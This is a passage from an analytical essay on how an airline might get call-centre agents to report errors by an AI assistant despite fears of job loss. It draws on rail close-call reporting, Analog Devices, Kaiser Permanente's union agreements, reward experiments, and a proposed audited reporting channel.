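*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the programme at four railroads for five years each. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three of them, though not all of these declines were statistically significant. Two railroads held fewer disciplinary hearings, and relations between workers and management over safety improved at all four. The railroads did not join at random, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. Ranney and colleagues found that having detailed reports helped more than having many. They also advise managers to settle disputes about immunity in a way that encourages people to report again.

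The programme was hard to keep going. Two of the original four railroads were freight railroads, and both had left by 2019. In 2023 all the largest freight railroads committed to joining, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes how one of them tried it at three terminals. Many workers doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that the railroad would keep its promise not to punish them. The pilot was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. Reports often lacked the detail that reviewers needed. The railroad had also explained the pilot to workers over two days, between jobs, so anyone who was absent or joined later missed it.

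An airline that starts a reporting scheme a few months before it announces job cuts should expect workers to distrust it. Even a trusted scheme of this kind would address only the fear of blame.

### Job guarantees

A job guarantee also addresses the fear of replacement. The best evidence for such a guarantee comes from a factory programme that asked workers for improvements, not reports of AI failures. In 1987 Analog Devices, a US chip maker with a tradition of avoiding layoffs, began training employees to find and remove the causes of defects. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) reports that by July 1990 defects had fallen from 500 to 50 per million products and the share of usable chips had almost doubled. But the company could now make more than it could sell, and in 1990 it cut its workforce by nearly 12% in its first layoff.

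Until then, the number of improvement teams had grown steadily. Afterwards the programme stalled. Art Schneiderman, who ran it, recalled, "People didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." Two years later, on-time deliveries had fallen from 96% to 89%. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because the reorganisation also took up managers' time.

Sterman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the company had kept its no-layoff policy. Profits were lower at first, but by 1993 quality, revenue and profits were all higher than with the layoff. The simulation assumes that layoffs discourage workers, so it can't prove that they do. It is more useful for showing how a guarantee can fail. The extra wages worsened the company's financial trouble, which distracted managers from the programme and made a takeover more likely, and new owners would almost certainly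 have abandoned the guarantee.

They also give a simple test of whether an employer can afford to promise no layoffs:

p ≤ s + a

Here p is the yearly growth in output per worker, s is the growth in sales, and a is the share of workers who leave voluntarily. In its boom years, Analog's sales grew by 27% a year and 10% to 20% of workers left, so it could have absorbed productivity growth of around 40%. By 1990, sales were growing by less than 10% and fewer than 5% of workers were leaving.

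Suppose the airline starts with 100 agents, its calls increase by 2% a year, and 10% of its agents leave each year. It can promise no layoffs without overstaffing if the assistant raises the number of calls each agent handles by no more than about 13% in the first year. If the assistant raises it by 25%, the airline will need about 82 agents but still have 90, so keeping the promise means paying eight agents it doesn't need. If productivity then levels off, normal departures will eliminate the surplus within a year. A guarantee may therefore cost little if the assistant brings a modest improvement, but a great deal if it can soon handle most calls alone.

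### Guarantees in union agreements

Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare provider, has had a job security guarantee since the early years of a partnership with its unions that began in 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections* reported that the guarantee had no expiry date and that Kaiser's head at the time said it would let employees take part wholeheartedly in restructuring. According to SEIU-UHW, a healthcare workers' union, when Kaiser wants to eliminate jobs, the two sides negotiate for at least 60 days over alternatives such as voluntary severance or early retirement. Anyone still affected then keeps their employment and income for at least a year while Kaiser and the union look for a comparable job. Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* also requires each region to have an appeal process, so workers don't have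 to rely on Kaiser's goodwill.

In 2025 Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees, added an agreement on AI. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) that some union members at a conference beforehand clearly feared AI would take their jobs, even though they had the guarantee. The guarantee may still have reduced their fear.

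The agreement is too new to show whether employees will report more AI failures. The researchers are also not fully independent, since Kochan had advised both sides on AI before the talks and both sides could comment on a draft of the study. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reports that workers were more receptive to AI when the reassurance came from union representatives they knew. If the airline has a guarantee, the agents' own representatives should probably explain it.

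Other unions are seeking similar terms. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes a three-year contract at a Washington bookshop that lets AI help its seven union members but not replace them. A bookshop gives up little by promising this, since AI can't yet shelve books or run the till, but employers with more to lose may refuse. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that an arbitration ruling in Ontario showed employers' resistance to putting such protections in contracts.

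### Paying for reports

The airline could also pay agents for each confirmed failure. In the table, an agent whom nobody can blame and who can't affect the rollout still loses the equivalent of a day's pay by reporting a real failure, so the payment would have to exceed a day's pay to change that agent's mind. At 60 confirmed reports a month, the payments would cost about as much as three full-time agents.

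The closest experiment concerns employees' ideas for improving a technology company's products and processes. In *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth (2014) report that the company randomly chose which of 19 teams would receive rewards for approved ideas. IZA's *How to make your employees creative* explains that the company paid for ideas it put into practice and paid more if the client rated the result highly. The rewards made the ideas much better. More people took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total did not change. The wider participation lasted after the rewards ended.

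So rewards don't have to bring in many poor submissions, at least if the employer pays only for those that pass a review. But unlike those employees, who couldn't create a good idea through sabotage, an agent can create an AI failure by typing half a question. The airline should therefore pay only for failures on real calls and check what the agent typed.

Large payments also encourage guesses. If filing a report takes time that the agent values at $2 and a confirmed failure pays $20, the agent gains on average by reporting any AI output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With a payment of $4, the chance would have to be more than 50%. Small payments discourage guesses but don't compensate an agent who fears being replaced.

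Repeated reports are another problem. If all 100 agents report the same faulty refund rule at $20 each, the airline pays $2,000 to learn of one fault. Paying only the first agent would reward speed over detail. The airline could instead set a fixed sum for each fault and divide it among everyone who reports it before the repair.

Agents could instead receive a share of what the airline saves. Kaiser's workforce gets bonuses for meeting performance targets, and Kochan and colleagues describe a joint task force that looks for savings to help meet those targets. A bonus like this gives workers some of the benefit of a better AI system. But if the repaired refund rule saves the airline $50,000 and agents receive a tenth of that, each of the 100 agents gets $50, whether or not they reported anything. An agent who expects to be gone before the bonus is paid expects to get nothing.

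A share in the gains can even discourage reports. If the bonus depends on how many calls the assistant handles, an agent who reports a fault serious enough to shut it down lowers everyone's bonus. Basing the bonus on repairs, or on how few wrong answers reach customers, would be safer. Collective ownership of the recordings that train the assistant would give agents more bargaining power, but few employers are likely to agree to it.

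### A separate place to object to the rollout

Agents can have good reasons to oppose the assistant even when its answers are right. They may think the airline is introducing it too quickly or cutting training to pay for it. If the only form is for errors, they have to describe these objections as errors or keep them to themselves. *AI Anonymous Tipline* also mixes objections with failure reports, because it collects complaints about forced adoption, accounts of AI going wrong and stories of quiet resistance in one place. A developer could find leads there but could not use it to count failures.

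*AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, provides another place to raise such objections. Under it, a task force of five union and five management members discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions. Either side can raise concerns, including about the use of AI in hiring, appraisal and discipline. The task force can make recommendations but can't stop a project. Kochan and colleagues therefore stress that its management members should include executives who make technology decisions.

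If the committee never changed anything, agents would soon go back to putting their complaints in the error form. The airline should require a written answer to each objection. It should use random audits, not the number of failure reports, to decide whether to expand or withdraw the assistant, so that agents can't slow the rollout by filing more reports. A single confirmed failure that endangers someone should still be enough to switch the assistant off, which leaves agents some reason to exaggerate how serious a failure was.

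Workers and managers can also review failure reports together. In the freight railroad's pilot, each terminal's team had four union members, a manager, a federal inspector and someone from the safety department. Their knowledge of the terminal helped them find the causes of problems even when a report gave few details. But one team replaced some outdated terminology only at its own terminal, although other terminals probably had the same problem. An airline that uses the same AI assistant at several call centres should tell all of them about every confirmed fault.

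Workers who report failures also need to hear what happened as a result. *Developing an effective corrective action process* (Multer, Ranney and colleagues, 2013) describes the rail programme's procedure, in which the railroad makes a change, monitors it and tells the workforce about it. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that trust grows when workers see that colleagues who report are not punished and that safety improves.

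Agents who fear replacement may not welcome news of a repair. The airline could also announce how many wrong answers the agents caught before customers heard them, but this would help only if managers used the figure when deciding how many agents to keep.

### What logs can replace, and what they miss

Software can record some failures without asking anyone to report them. The call centre can log each answer with the time and the assistant's version, along with when an agent rewrote a draft or a customer called back about the same booking. A program can also compare each answer with the airline's written policies, which would have caught the wrong refund rule the first time.

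But a log doesn't record why an agent changed a draft. Suppose agents rewrite 1,500 of the assistant's 10,000 answers in a month, 100 to correct a real error and the rest to make the answer shorter or friendlier. A reviewer who opened every rewrite would read 15 on average to find each error, compared with about 1.2 reports at the start of the earlier example.

The log also doesn't record errors that the agent corrects out loud without touching the screen, and a wrong answer that the agent believed looks the same in the log as a right one. If the written policy is out of date, the program that checks answers against it will approve wrong answers that match it. An experienced agent might notice all of these errors.

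More monitoring could make agents withhold more. Cawley (2026) relays a warning from the AI company Anthropic that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*. An agent who knows that the airline saves every correction may worry that it will use them to train a replacement or to judge who works too slowly. That agent can tell the caller the right rule without correcting the AI's draft. In the experiment by Cullen, Li and Li, people shared less once they learned that employers could train AI on records of their work. Nobody appears to have tested whether monitoring reduces reports of AI failures.

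The airline can lower this risk by logging what the assistant does without recording the agent's name, speed or keystrokes. It should tell agents what it records and how long it keeps the records. Kaiser must inform the union before it uses new AI to monitor productivity or performance, so workers at least don't discover the monitoring by accident.

### When the employer does plan to cut jobs

The main objection is that many employers can't honestly promise that jobs are safe. A speaker quoted in Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) said that about a third of chief executives intend to use AI to reduce headcount. He blamed employee sabotage on poor communication. But if an employer plans to cut jobs, saying so clearly will confirm its workers' fears.

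Even an employer with no such plans has a credibility problem. The airline wants its agents' reports now, but agents can foresee that it will have less reason to keep its promise once they have helped repair the assistant. A false promise might produce good reports for a while, but after the first layoff agents would have no reason to believe the next promise. The airline needs commitments that it can keep while cutting jobs, or that someone else can enforce.

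One option is a guarantee that lasts for a limited period. The airline may not know how many agents it will need in three years, but it can probably promise not to dismiss anyone because of the assistant in the next twelve months. If the promise has a fixed end date, though, an agent with two weeks left on it has almost as much to fear as one with no guarantee. A rolling guarantee, which the airline can end only by giving a year's notice, avoids this. A cautious agent may still worry that repairs to the assistant will outlast the guarantee.

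Severance pay reduces what agents lose if the airline dismisses them. Suppose the airline plans to cut 20 of its 100 jobs and each dismissed agent would need six months to find similar work. Six months' pay for all 20 would cost as much as the airline saves on their wages in the first six months after the cuts. The airline could put the money in a trust beforehand, so that the payments don't depend on a later decision by managers.

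The airline should pay severance to agents who stay until an agreed date and check a set number of randomly chosen answers, and the amount should be the same however many errors they find. If a manager decides instead who has cooperated enough to be paid, agents will report whatever they think the manager wants to hear. Kaiser's unions have negotiated voluntary severance, but no study seems to have tested whether severance of any kind improves error reports.

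The airline could also tell agents early who will leave and when. Going by the injury models, people who know they are leaving have less to lose by criticising the assistant under their own names. But they also have little reason to bother, so the airline would have to pay them for their reports.

Having someone outside the airline receive reports can protect agents whatever the airline plans for their jobs, because the recipient doesn't need to promise anything about those jobs. But this mainly prevents retaliation, so the airline should also rely more on random audits and customer complaints, which don't depend on agents' expectations about their jobs.

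Laws can guarantee some of what an employer would otherwise have to promise. According to the Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*, a state law signed in autumn 2026 requires large businesses to give customers timely access to human agents during business hours. An airline that serves California therefore can't replace all its human agents, though it can still employ fewer. Another new law requires a human to review and corroborate any AI system's decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. Neither law protects an agent from a manager who personally decides to discipline or dismiss them for complaining too much.

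### A channel for the call centre

Suppose the airline expects to need fewer agents eventually but doesn't know when. Before it opens the channel, it signs an agreement with the agents' union, or with elected representatives if there is no union. The agreement includes a rolling twelve-month guarantee, severance held in trust, and a ban on using failure reports in appraisals or job cuts. An arbitrator can enforce the agreement.

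An agent who sees a wrong answer clicks a button beside it. The software attaches the conversation and the assistant's version, and the agent enters the right answer and notes whether the caller heard the wrong one. This takes about a minute, which the airline counts as working time. A second button, for concerns about how the airline uses the assistant, opens a different form that goes to a joint committee.

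Failure reports go to an outside company that works for both the airline and the union. The company can contact the agent with questions. Within two working days, it tries to reproduce the error, combines repeated reports, and removes the agent's name and the call number. If a wrong answer could endanger someone, it alerts the airline within the hour. An agent who reports an honest mistake by the end of the next shift has immunity, even if a supervisor later finds the recording.

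An agent from another site and a developer then judge separately whether the assistant's answer was wrong and how serious the error was. They also judge some answers that nobody reported, without knowing which answers were reported. A third reviewer settles disagreements. The airline must fix each confirmed fault within two weeks or explain why it hasn't, and the outside company passes the reply to whoever reported the fault. Everyone who reported a confirmed fault shares a small payment for it.

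Every month the airline audits 500 randomly chosen answers, and the outside company makes 50 test calls in which the assistant shows the agent a planted error. No real customer can hear these errors, and the test caller learns whether the agent gave the right answer anyway. The outside company removes reports of the planted errors before the reviewers see the other reports.

If reviewing a report takes 15 minutes and auditing an answer takes three, two reviewers who each check all 70 reports and 500 answers a month would together need about 85 hours, or about half of one full-time job. The outside company's fee would be extra.

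Now suppose the airline gives notice that it will end the guarantee, and agents react as in the earlier example, where they reported half as many real failures and five times as many false ones. The monthly figures might look like this:

| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports received | 70 | 79 |
| Reports that reviewers confirm | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers in the audit of 500 | 10 | 10 |
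| Test calls with the right answer despite the planted error, of 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Planted errors reported, of 50 | 15 | 8 |
| Concerns sent to the joint committee | 12 | 3 |

The number of reports has barely changed, and the audit suggests that the assistant hasn't either. Agents still give the right answer on half of the test calls, so they seem to notice as many errors as before, but they report only eight of those 25 instead of 15, which suggests that they are keeping quiet about some errors. Confirmed reports have fallen from 60 of 70 to 30 of 79, which suggests that agents are also exaggerating. Hardly anyone writes to the committee, perhaps because agents have given up on it and now put their objections on the error form.

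The drop in confirmed reports is too large to be chance. The drop from 15 to eight planted errors might be, so the airline should wait for about three months of test calls before it concludes that agents have become more silent. It should also look for signs that a monthly total can hide:

- Reports come from fewer people.
- Agents report errors they caught, but never ones they read to a caller.
- More reports leave out the right answer.
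- Agents rate failures as more serious than reviewers do, and the gap grows.
- Accurate reports of trivial faults suddenly increase after news about jobs.

None of these signs proves a motive. New agents may leave out the right answer because they don't know it, and reviewers may have become stricter. The outside company can check whether a change is limited to agents whose jobs are at risk, without identifying those agents to the airline.

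If agents stop reporting failures, the airline should ask their representatives what has changed and audit more calls until reporting recovers. It should not set a monthly quota of reports, which would only encourage agents to invent some. If agents are exaggerating, the airline should answer the objections the committee has left unanswered. It should discipline an agent only if reviewers find clear evidence of deliberate fabrication, because agents who fear punishment for an unconfirmed report will stop reporting failures they aren't sure about.
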